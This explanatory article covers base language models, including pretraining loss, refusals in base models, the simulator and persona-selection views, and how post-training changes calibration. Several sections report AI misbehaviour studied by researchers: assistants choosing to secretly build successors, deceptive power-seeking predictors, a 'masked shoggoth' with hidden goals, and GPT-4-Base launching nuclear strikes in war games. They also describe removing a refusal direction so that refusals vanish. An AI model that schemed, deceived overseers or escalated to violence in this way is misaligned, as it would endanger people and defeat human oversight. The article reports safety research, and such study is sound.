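# The base model: a language model before it is trained to be an assistant

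## What a base model is and where the boundary lies

A base model is a large language model trained only to predict text. Its developers take a very large body of writing, such as web pages, books, computer code and forum threads, and adjust the model until it predicts that writing well. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as base models, and further training teaches them to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse some requests. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, use the term only for models "that have undergone pre-training but not subsequent training phases". "Pretrained model" and "raw model" usually mean the same thing.

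That definition was nearly enough for the models of around 2020. It has become harder to apply because developers now include instructions, worked answers and even refusals in the first stage's training text, and the web pages they collect contain much more chatbot output than before.

### Predicting the next token

Before training starts, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model's only task is to predict the next token by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the tokens so far. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the training procedure. The model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, start out random. The training program feeds in a sequence, collects the model's prediction at each position, and calculates the loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the real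 text. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to make the real text more probable. A large run repeats this over trillions of tokens.

The loss is the average negative log probability of the true next token. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\ell(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose, with invented numbers and one token per word, that a model gives "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", then gives "like" 0.20 and "chocolate" 0.02. The negative natural logs are 3.00, 1.61 and 3.91, and their average, the loss, is 2.84. If more training lifts "chocolate" to 0.10 and changes nothing else, the loss drops to 2.30. Raising $e$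 to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which falls here from about 17 to 10. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Greene points out that the same quantity measures compression. With base-2 logarithms, the sum for a text is the smallest number of bits needed to store it without loss using the model. The three predictions above take about 12.3 bits before the improvement and 10 after it.

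A model trained only to predict text can end up doing mathematics. The usual explanation is that good prediction requires considerable competence. Marks and colleagues give the example of a text that reads "What is 347 × 28?" followed by the start of a worked solution. To continue it accurately, a model has to have learned the method of long multiplication.

### Getting an answer out of a base model

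The loss rewards a base model for predicting the text that comes next, whether or not that text answers a question. Given only the line "What is the boiling point of ethanol?", the model will produce something that could plausibly follow it in a document, such as a reply on a forum or the next question on a chemistry worksheet. This makes a base model's quality hard to judge by talking to it, which *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) gives as one reason for releasing two instruction-tuned versions of Lucie-7B, an open multilingual model.

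One way to get an answer from a base model is to write a prompt in which an answer is the most likely text to come next. A "few-shot" prompt, which starts with three or four questions and their answers, often works. Another way is to lay the text out as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and let the model write the assistant's next turn. Marks and colleagues cite a 2021 prompt by Askell and others at Anthropic that opened with fourteen conversations in which the assistant was helpful. Such prompts narrow down what kind of document the model is continuing, without changing its weights.

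Small details of a prompt's format can greatly affect a base model's output. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that the base version of Google's Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when prompted in Gemma's own chat format. They got usable output after adding colons to the speaker labels and renaming the second speaker from "model" to "assistant". To their surprise, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B handled Qwen's chat format without trouble.

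### The stages that follow

Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on example prompts paired with the desired responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards responses that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics or code. In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT with SFT and then RLHF. By 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek had made large-scale reinforcement learning the main part of post-training for its R1 model. For a preliminary version, R1-Zero, it applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT. Researchers still dispute how much new ability these methods add.

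Much of the effort has shifted from pretraining to post-training. Lambert reproduces estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining fell from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training rose from 5% to 55%.

Even so, frontier developers continue to measure the base model by itself. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's internal figures for log-perplexity, another name for the loss defined above. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes log-perplexity as a measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. Raschka reported the figures the same day and took them as evidence from a closed lab that pretraining has not reached a plateau. The figures cover the base models behind 13 OpenAI releases and internal systems since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out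 text from OpenAI's codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The yearly drop in perplexity itself rose from roughly 2% to roughly 14%.

The chart also shows how much a product can differ from the base model it is built on. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score nearly the same, though they appeared almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. He also cautions that scores are not directly comparable between models with different tokenizers, that the held-out set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord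 suspects the bend in the curve is a measurement artefact. A low loss on held-out code is also possible with any amount of instruction data in the pretraining mix.

### Rival meanings

People confuse several related terms with "base model", including "foundation model". Stanford researchers introduced that phrase in 2021, and it covers any broadly trained model that people adapt to many tasks, including image models and models that have had post-training. Some developers use it more narrowly, as in the Lucie-7B paper, where it means the raw model.

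"Open-weight" describes who can download a model, not how far its training went. The open-weight models in OpenAI's *gpt oss* model card reason step by step and refuse some requests, so they are well past the base stage. A base model can also have unreleased weights. Marks and colleagues print a story continuation from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights Anthropic has never released.

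A helpful-only model has learned to follow instructions but has had little or no training to refuse. It has been through post-training and answers questions like any other assistant, though it can look "raw" because it complies with nearly everything. Labs use such models to test for dangerous capabilities.

Software developers have a fourth habit of usage: they call whatever model they fine-tune the base model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* list uses the term in both this sense and the strict one. One table, headed "Base GPT models", contains GPT-3-era models such as davinci and curie, which are base models in the strict sense. Another lists a "recommended replacement base model" for customers whose fine-tuned models are about to stop working. The replacement listed for a fine-tuned GPT-4 is GPT-5.5, a finished assistant. The product page for OpenAI's *davinci-002* uses the strict sense: GPT base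 models "are not trained with instruction following".

### When the pretraining text contains assistants

The strict sense, "trained only to predict the next token", does not by itself distinguish a base model from a fine-tuned one, because SFT normally minimises the same next-token loss as pretraining. The Lucie-7B developers note that this loss can be computed on the assistant's responses alone or on the instructions as well, and in the second case the arithmetic is identical to pretraining. The difference lies in the training text, which has changed over time.

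Refusals show this most clearly. Base models already refuse some harmful requests, although many researchers had assumed that models learn to do so only in post-training. Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B) and to their chat versions, and counted responses that opened with phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for the chat models. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

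The researchers then computed a "refusal direction" by averaging a model's internal activations over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, and subtracting one average from the other. Adding this direction to the base models' activations raised the refusal rate above 88%. In Qwen and Gemma, removing it nearly eliminated refusals, and a direction computed from the chat model also worked in the base model. For those two, chat training seems to have strengthened a refusal mechanism that the base models already had.

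Base models can refuse harmful requests without having read ChatGPT transcripts. LLaMA 1, whose web data all predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, still refused about half of them. But its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version moralised at length, and removing the refusal direction did not stop them. A commenter on the post tried Pythia 12B, whose public training data also predate ChatGPT, and it refused 13% of the time. With a one-paragraph preamble describing a helpful, polite AI assistant, it refused 100% of the time, though many of these refusals were statements that it did not understand. Another commenter suggested that base models refuse because assistants in ordinary writing quite often decline to do harmful things, and that a base model would probably predict more compliance from a "henchman".

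Older text is probably enough to produce some refusals, with newer text supplying the polished chatbot manner. The exact rates are unreliable because, as Kissane and colleagues say, small edits to a prompt change them a lot. Still, current models differ widely. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that a Qwen base model refused 97.5% of 200 directly stated harmful requests, compared with 47.5% for a LLaMA and 29.5% for a Ministral.

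Some assistant transcripts leak into pretraining data, but developers also add such material on purpose. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2 lists "high-quality multi-task instruction data" among the pretraining ingredients. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a set of synthetic dialogues in which one party makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why. To vary the text, the dialogues often use personal names or occupations instead of the labels "User" and "Assistant". In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding regular safety reflections to pretraining cut the success rate of attacks on the base model from 9.89% to 2.92%, before any SFT.

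Outsiders often cannot tell what data a base model was trained on. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), reports that benchmark scores sometimes rise when researchers train a model with random rewards, which ought to happen only if the model had already been trained on something close to the test questions. Such contamination made the results of many early experiments in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on the Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 base models hard to interpret.

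*Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes an extreme case, a tiny model pretrained from scratch on only chat dialogue. It was trained on 1.485 billion tokens with the standard next-token objective, followed by SFT. Before SFT, it was a base model by its place in the training sequence, but it had read only conversations between assistants and users. It seems best to use "base" to mean that a model has not yet had post-training, and always to check separately what its pretraining text contained.

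### Mid-training and Prelude 9B

Even the point in training where the base model ends is not always clear. Many developers end pretraining with a phase called mid-training, which is next-token training on a smaller, selected dataset, often with a longer context and a good share of problems and solutions. Most developers consider the resulting model a base model, although it may already be quite good at exam questions.

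OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, released Prelude 9B in December 2026. According to its *Prelude 9B* announcement, the consortium trained the model on about 10 trillion tokens and published checkpoints from before and after the "anneal", the closing phase of training, in which the size of each weight adjustment shrinks towards zero and the data mix usually changes. Both checkpoints are base models by the rule above. Comparing them would show how much assistant-like behaviour the anneal adds, though the consortium had not yet published the data for that phase when it announced the model.

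The announcement describes Prelude as "a base model, not an assistant", with no refusal behaviour or conversational ability. Given the results of Kissane and colleagues, it is safer to read that as a description of the training than as a prediction of how the model will respond to a harmful request. Prelude's knowledge runs to the end of 2025, so its web text very probably includes three years of chatbot output.

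### Models that have never met a chatbot

One way to avoid the problem is to train on text from before chatbots existed. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a 13-billion-parameter base model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text, all from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and amount of compute. The twin does better overall, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap. The two models perform similarly on core language understanding and numeracy.

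However, comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of chatbot text. Their training data is also separated by most of a century, and the old text is full of scanning errors. In the team's experiments, models trained on raw machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Some later text also slipped into the old data, and talkie recognizes the United Nations. Its conversational version is even less like a model from 1930, because Claude models graded its answers and took part in the chats used for its final round of SFT. After that process, an earlier, smaller version answered in listicles.

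*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter attempt to keep modern influence out. TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff, was instruction-tuned only on responses whose words came from the historical source passage or a short list of function words, though Claude Opus still wrote the instructions for the first thousand examples. Keeping modern influence out makes the model less capable. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the TypewriterLM base model gets 43.3% right, against 55.8% for talkie and 77.4% for the smaller but modern Qwen3-4B. A weak model may fail to refuse, or fail to answer, for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

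### Changing what the model reads about AI

A better-controlled design keeps the modern web text and varies one kind of content. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the writing about AI. They pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. They trained one on the unfiltered text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, along with material about hostile machines from fiction. For the other two, they added about 1% of synthetic documents to the unfiltered text, showing AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other. The filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, which gives a rough idea of how much of it discusses AI. That figure doesn't show how much of the data is chatbot transcripts, and published counts of those are scarce.

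The test gave the model 4,174 scenarios in which it was an AI assistant choosing between an aligned and a misaligned option. In a typical one, the assistant chooses whether to secretly build its successor to share its own values. On the main set of questions, the unfiltered base model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Filtering lowered this to 31%, the documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%, and those about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

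Much of the difference remained after post-training. All four models had the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and were then trained on pairs of better and worse answers. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model scored 34% and the one with the good examples scored 9%. Adding the good examples only in mid-training, the last tenth of the run, gave most of the benefit.

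The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers wrote the synthetic documents around the scenarios in the main question set. On a second set that they held back, the good examples worked just as well (40% down to 6%), but the bad ones made no difference. After post-training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI did better than the unfiltered one. The error bars cover changes in prompt wording but not variation between training runs, and choosing between two options is very different from taking actions. The experiment does establish fairly well that a base model already makes predictions about how an "AI assistant" behaves before post-training, and that developers can shift those predictions by changing about 1% of its training data.

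## The base model as simulator and the assistant as a character

Before anyone trains them to be assistants, base models already predict how an "AI assistant" would behave. This suggests that a chat assistant can be thought of as a character whose lines the model writes. The best-known early statement of the idea is the essay *Simulators*, which the pseudonymous researcher janus published in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. janus had spent hundreds of hours generating text with GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, and thought that the usual vocabulary of AI safety described it badly.

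### Agents, oracles and tools

That vocabulary sorted imagined AI systems by what they would do. Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators*, a blog post about the essay, illustrates three of the types with global warming. An agent would work to stop global warming without further instructions. A genie would carry out one order, such as writing and sending an angry letter to the coal industry, and then wait for the next. An oracle would only answer questions about how to stop it. janus's list also includes the tool, a system built for one narrow job, such as Google Maps.

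GPT, which in the essay means any model trained on next-token prediction, fits none of these. An agent pursues a goal, but GPT will argue either side of a question depending on the prompt. Its training text comes from people with incompatible goals, and some tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, express no goal. An oracle tries to give true answers, but GPT is trained to produce realistic text, so if the likely author of a document would get a fact wrong, the best prediction is the wrong fact. Engineers design a tool for its task, but nobody designed GPT specifically for translation or fiction. GPT can still behave like any of the three if the prompt makes that the likely continuation.

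janus calls it a simulator instead. To generate text, a program gets the model's probabilities for the next token, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats:

$$x_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

The simulator is the rule that moves the text forward with each repetition, somewhat as the laws of physics move a physical situation forward. A simulacrum is anything that appears in the text and develops under that rule, such as a person, a chatbot, a room full of people arguing, or a computer printing stock prices. janus thinks that judging GPT by one bad answer is like judging the laws of physics by one student's failed exam, since another prompt may produce a character who knows the answer. For example, GPT-3's accuracy at sorting lists rose by 400% when the prompt looked like Python code.

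The essay's most important claim for AI safety is the "prediction orthogonality thesis", that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, at any skill level up to the model's own limit. For example, a good predictor of chess games can predict bad players as well as good ones, without aiming for either player to win.

### Does "simulator" add anything to "predictor"?

Several researchers think the word "simulator" misleads people. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, doubts that it adds much to saying that the model predicts which token would come next in its training data. Barnes's *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs* gives the example of people who imagined breaking into a computer by having a very good model simulate its terminal and reading off the secrets. But the correct prediction is whatever would have followed if that text had appeared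 in the training set. If the text describes an expensive experiment that nobody has run, what follows is probably an invented result, so you could not learn the real result even from a perfect predictor.

Hallucinations pose a similar problem for the simulator view. In *You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating*, a model writes reviews of non-existent films in the voices of characters known for their honesty. A faithful simulation of an honest person would presumably admit to not having heard of the film, but a next-token predictor continues the review because text that starts like a film review usually continues as one.

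*Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* adds that a prompt rarely picks out a single author. The model's prediction is better described as an average over all the people or processes $z$ that might have produced the text so far, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_z p(z \mid x_{\le t})\; p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}, z)$$

The same post points out that a model can be very good at prediction and still bad at generating text. Barnes expects small errors to accumulate over a long generation until the text no longer resembles anything in the training data.

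*llms cannot usefully be moral patients* quotes two harsher critics. Habryka thinks the essay's core thesis is wrong, and Turner thinks talk of simulation often gives "a false sense of understanding". Habryka's main complaint is about mechanism, since a model that completes a hard sum is probably just working out the sum, without representing the mind of whoever wrote it down.

But janus was describing how the text develops and made almost no claim about what happens inside the network. Each step of the simulation adds one token, however the model arrives at it. A commenter under Barnes's post argues that the simulator frame adds something to "next-token prediction" because it reminds us that the tokens came from many different agents, so behaviour should change when the context makes a different agent likely. That seems right, but it is a modest claim. The essay works as a description of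 base models' behaviour, but readers who took it as an account of the models' inner workings, or as a limit on their abilities, read more into it than janus claimed.

### The assistant as a selected character

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic extend the idea to finished assistants, crediting janus among others. In their persona selection model, a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, though the model can still simulate the others. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the Assistant as a "privileged persona", one that has gained weight while the others have lost it.

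In terms of the formula above, post-training changes the weights on $z$. Some invented numbers show how this might work. Suppose a model gives 2% weight to the Assistant being malicious and 98% to its being a decent programmer. Suppose also that a malicious Assistant would put a security hole in a simple program 90% of the time, and a decent one would do so by accident 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one training example with a security hole raises the weight on "malicious" from 2% to 27%, and a second raises it to 87%.

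Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also express a wish to harm people, even when the conversation has nothing to do with code. The effect disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. A decent programmer would also comply with that request, so complying no longer suggests a bad character. Marks and colleagues find this evidence persuasive, though they think it goes too far to treat fine-tuning strictly as Bayesian updating.

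Their account leaves open whether an assistant contains anything with goals besides its characters. A popular cartoon shows the language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing a friendly mask. On this "masked shoggoth" view, the underlying model has its own, possibly very alien, goals and plays the Assistant only while that serves them. On the opposite view, called the "operating system" view, the model is a neutral engine and only the characters have goals. A looser version of the operating system view allows for small additions in post-training, such as a filter that blocks sexual content.

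The "router" view lies between these views. It holds that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing which character speaks. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to make Alice lie, or to switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the user gets a false impression although neither character is dishonest, and someone who studied only the characters' motives would miss this.

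### Three tests of the competing views

In one experiment, Marks and colleagues wrote a user message that offered the assistant two tasks and left the choice to a coin flip. In one version, heads meant working out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The full test paired each of five tasks the assistant likes with each of five it dislikes, and swapped heads and tails, for 50 prompts in all. Sonnet 4.5 consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model favoured neither, choosing that outcome about 50% of the time.

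This result is hard to reconcile with a strict operating-system view, because a neutral engine should have treated the coin as fair when the user was speaking. Supporters of that view can answer that the Assistant's preferences influence what other characters say. On the shoggoth view, the model itself has acquired preferences, but they match the Assistant's, which we wouldn't expect from an alien with hidden aims. The model may instead have learned to expect stories to turn out the way the Assistant would like. The result provides little evidence for or against the router view, since any mechanism that makes agreeable outcomes more likely in the text would produce the same numbers.

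The result is more informative about base models, because it suggests that post-training introduced this particular bias. It can't rule out every preference in the base model, though. The researchers based the ten tasks on what the finished assistant likes and dislikes, and averaging over them could hide other kinds of preference.

Given the bare text "Please write me a poem about cats", with nothing to mark it as a user's message, Claude Opus 4.6 produced the closing lines of a Jupyter notebook file, as if the request had been a string in a programmer's document. A base model might well do the same. Marks and colleagues count Claude's output as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view, because a model with its own aims should show some sign of them when it isn't playing the assistant, and they typically see none. The output fits the operating-system view well, and it also fits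 the router view if the chat format triggers the choice of character. But the absence of visible goals in a few lines of file metadata is weak evidence about what a model would do when something was at stake.

Some effects of post-training carry over beyond chat. When a document opens as a numbered recipe for making anthrax, Sonnet 4.5 always changes the subject. Researchers have found a few internal features, under 1% in one study, that exist only after post-training, and many of these concern refusal or the chat format. So a post-trained model is more than a base model with a different prompt. Marks and colleagues do not think these observations do much to show which of the three views is right.

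For the third test, in *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight chat models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role, using five different prompts per role. They averaged the internal activations for each role and identified the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to professionals such as reviewers and analysts, and the default Assistant was very near the professional end. They defined the "Assistant axis" as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over the roles.

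The researchers found nearly identical main directions before post-training, when they fed the Gemma 2 27B base model text that its chat version had written. This shows that the base model distinguishes the same kinds of character when it reads them, but doesn't quite show that it would write them.

In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the activations of the corresponding base models, and had the base models complete openings such as "My job is to". The completions described therapists, consultants and other helpful people more often, and religious or spiritual callings less often. The Assistant therefore seems to come from helpful human characters in the pretraining text, with the idea of being an AI added later. This supports persona selection and is evidence against the view that post-training builds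 the Assistant from nothing. It doesn't rule out a shoggoth, because a shoggoth with hidden motives would also need to know how to play the Assistant.

Training also ties the model only loosely to the Assistant character. When Lu and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B away from the Assistant end, told it to play an economist and asked where it came from, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Chat models drifted the same way without being pushed during conversations about a user's emotional troubles or about the AI's own nature. Prompts that assigned a harmful persona got harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% for the same questions without the persona.

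A base model may not even have a default self to drift from. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) notes that some post-trained models can recognise their own writing out of context, while base models cannot. It argues that the post-trained models are recognising the Assistant's style.

### The argument that base models are safer

All this suggests an argument that base models are safer than assistants, or at least less like agents:

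1. Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token.
2. A predictor need not prefer any outcome in the world to any other.
3. So any goals that show up in its output belong to the characters it simulates.

The claim about what pretraining rewards is largely true of the loss, though Barnes points out that training also shapes the model's work on early tokens so that it helps with later ones. The bigger difficulty is that a reward does not determine what a model becomes. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list several things a pretrained model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics, a predictive model of the world, and "a deceptive agent trying to gain power in the world". All of them could score well on the training text but behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. They think a true predictor is the easiest of these to produce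 through training, because prediction is such a simple objective. That is a judgement about how training works, and nobody has demonstrated it.

The claim that a predictor need not prefer any outcome has better support. During pretraining the model never acts on anything, because the text it learns from is already written. A commenter on Barnes's post considers two equally likely next tokens, one of which would make the rest of the document easier to predict. A model that shifted probability towards that token would make its current prediction worse and gain nothing later, because the document doesn't change. Reinforcement learning is different because it scores text that the model itself has produced. The coin-flip result for Sonnet 4.5's base model also supports the claim. But none of this shows that a predictor can't have preferences, and Hubinger and colleagues assume in their analysis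 that it does no long-range scheming.

If both premises hold, it follows fairly naturally that the goals belong to the characters. Barnes describes one way this conclusion could fail, which she calls speculative. A model that simulates some agent often enough might absorb that agent. For instance, it could come to predict text by supposing that the author is a language model trying to predict text well, and then reasoning as that author would.

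Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that a base model has no goals of its own. The model could still be unsafe, depending on what it writes and what people connect it to. According to the prediction orthogonality thesis, it can simulate agents with any goals, including dangerous ones. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a predictor that imitates another AI without its users noticing. For example, someone might prompt a very capable base model for a research paper from several years in the future. If the model predicts that AI systems will be writing such papers by then, its best prediction is what an AI would write, and if it predicts that this AI will be malign, the paper may be malign too. They propose choosing prompts that make a human author more likely, and they still regard careful prompting of predictors as the safest known route to somewhat superhuman abilities.

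The experiment by Tice and colleagues showed that current base models already give a mixed picture of AI characters. Users cannot rely on these models to decline harmful requests.

### GPT-4's base model in a war game

A war game is the best-known case of a base model behaving badly with no sign of a plan. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model govern eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and GPT-3.5 described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios. Four were chat models and the fifth was the base model GPT-4-Base.

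In every scenario, about 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions were nuclear. The highest rate for any chat model was 0.21%, and GPT-4 itself never used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." However, its overall escalation score in the study's neutral scenario was slightly lower than GPT-3.5's (19.1 against 20.9), because GPT-3.5 took about twice as many actions and much of its score came from milder ones.

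Rivera and colleagues reported GPT-4-Base's results separately and warned that it does not represent models in use. They had expected its answers to be less precise and less safe, and they call the whole study a proof of concept. Because its context window was shorter, they also had to leave the record of past actions out of its prompt, though they found that similar prompt changes made no significant difference.

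GPT-4-Base need not have wanted a war to have a 7% nuclear rate. A player choosing at random from 27 actions would pick each one 3.7% of the time, so 7% is less than twice what chance would produce. The model may have been predicting a reckless leader, or it may have followed the instructions poorly. Either behavior would be disastrous in a system with real weapons.

No one appears to have repeated the comparison with a newer base model. Later war games mostly test finished assistants, which are not peaceful either. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) pitted frontier models, including GPT-5.2, against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models readily made nuclear threats and never chose a concession, though all-out nuclear war was rare. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) describes earlier studies as finding "unpredictable escalation" in general.

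In a more recent test, two base models could at least begin to act as programming agents when the surrounding software gave them a task and a way to carry it out. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested the base versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and MiMo-V2.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. In a large share of its attempts, the Qwen base model edited the source code and tested the result. Its main weaknesses were recovering from errors and finishing the job. The MiMo base model more often kept exploring the code without making a useful edit. The post-trained versions were more reliable, but they ran in a different software framework, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to post-training.

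## How much post-training adds to the base model

If post-training mainly selects a character that the base model could already write, it may also mainly draw out skills the model learned in pretraining and teach few new ones. Marks and colleagues give the example of programming. A base model is trained on a lot of good and bad code. It can write good code but often doesn't, because good code is not always the most probable continuation. Training it to write good code would then bring out a skill it already had.

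Marks and colleagues stress that researchers have a very poor understanding of how far this holds. Reinforcement learning can create abilities from nothing, since networks that began with random weights have reached superhuman play at chess and Go without studying human games. It is much less clear how much current post-training adds to a model already trained on a large part of the web.

### Calibration and diversity

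A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers to which it gives 80% probability, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, counting larger groups for more:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

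where $B_m$ is the $m$-th group. Base models do fairly well by this standard on multiple-choice questions, and post-training makes them worse even when their accuracy improves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, credit this finding to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. They also checked the reports for nine later model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

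It isn't clear which stage of post-training worsens calibration. The GPT-4 report showed worse calibration after RLHF. But in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that instruction tuning worsened the calibration of LLaMA-7B, especially with machine-written training examples, while RLHF left it roughly unchanged.

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Base and Llama 2 Chat. They sampled twelve answers to each of 1,000 questions from two trivia-style datasets and treated how much the answers varied in meaning as a sign of uncertainty. They then measured how often a right answer came with less uncertainty than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. The base model scored 87.5% on the first dataset and 77.8% on the second, against 79.2% and 68.1% for the chat model. When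 they spread the twelve samples over six rewordings of each question, the base model's scores barely changed, but the chat model's rose to 83.6% and 73.1%.

This score measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so a model could do well on it and still be overconfident throughout. The effect of rewording, which closed about half the gap, is more informative. The chat model apparently still had some of the information about its own uncertainty, but its answers to any single wording didn't show it.

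Post-training can also make a model's answers more alike. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports a 2024 finding by Kirk and colleagues that RLHF made summaries less diverse but made no meaningful difference to diversity when models followed general instructions. One proposed cause is that human raters tend to prefer answers to which the base model already assigns high probability, even when other answers are equally correct, a bias that collecting more ratings would not fix.

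Skobelev and colleagues measure diversity by how often two answers to the same prompt coincide. If $p$ is the distribution of human answers and $q$ the model's, the ratio is

$$R = \frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2}$$

Suppose people split evenly between two answers to a survey question, so two random people agree half the time. A model that picks the first answer 95% of the time agrees with itself 90.5% of the time, so the ratio $R$ is 90.5/50, or 1.81. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary less than people's.

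In one experiment, three of four small models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on three large social surveys. On human-written solutions to programming problems, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, and those below 1 meant that the model's output was too varied. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on enough human answers brought the ratios close to 1 on the surveys and moved them towards 1, from both directions, on the programming problems. This shows that SFT doesn't inherently narrow a model's output, and that with enough data the model takes on the variety of the new text. The models had already been through instruction tuning, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a base model.

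Both kinds of change look more like reweighting than learning. But a model could acquire new skills while also becoming less varied and worse calibrated, so these measurements don't show whether it did.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known claim that post-training adds little is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in their 2023 paper on a model called LIMA. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". As evidence, they trained a base model to follow instructions well using only 1,000 examples.

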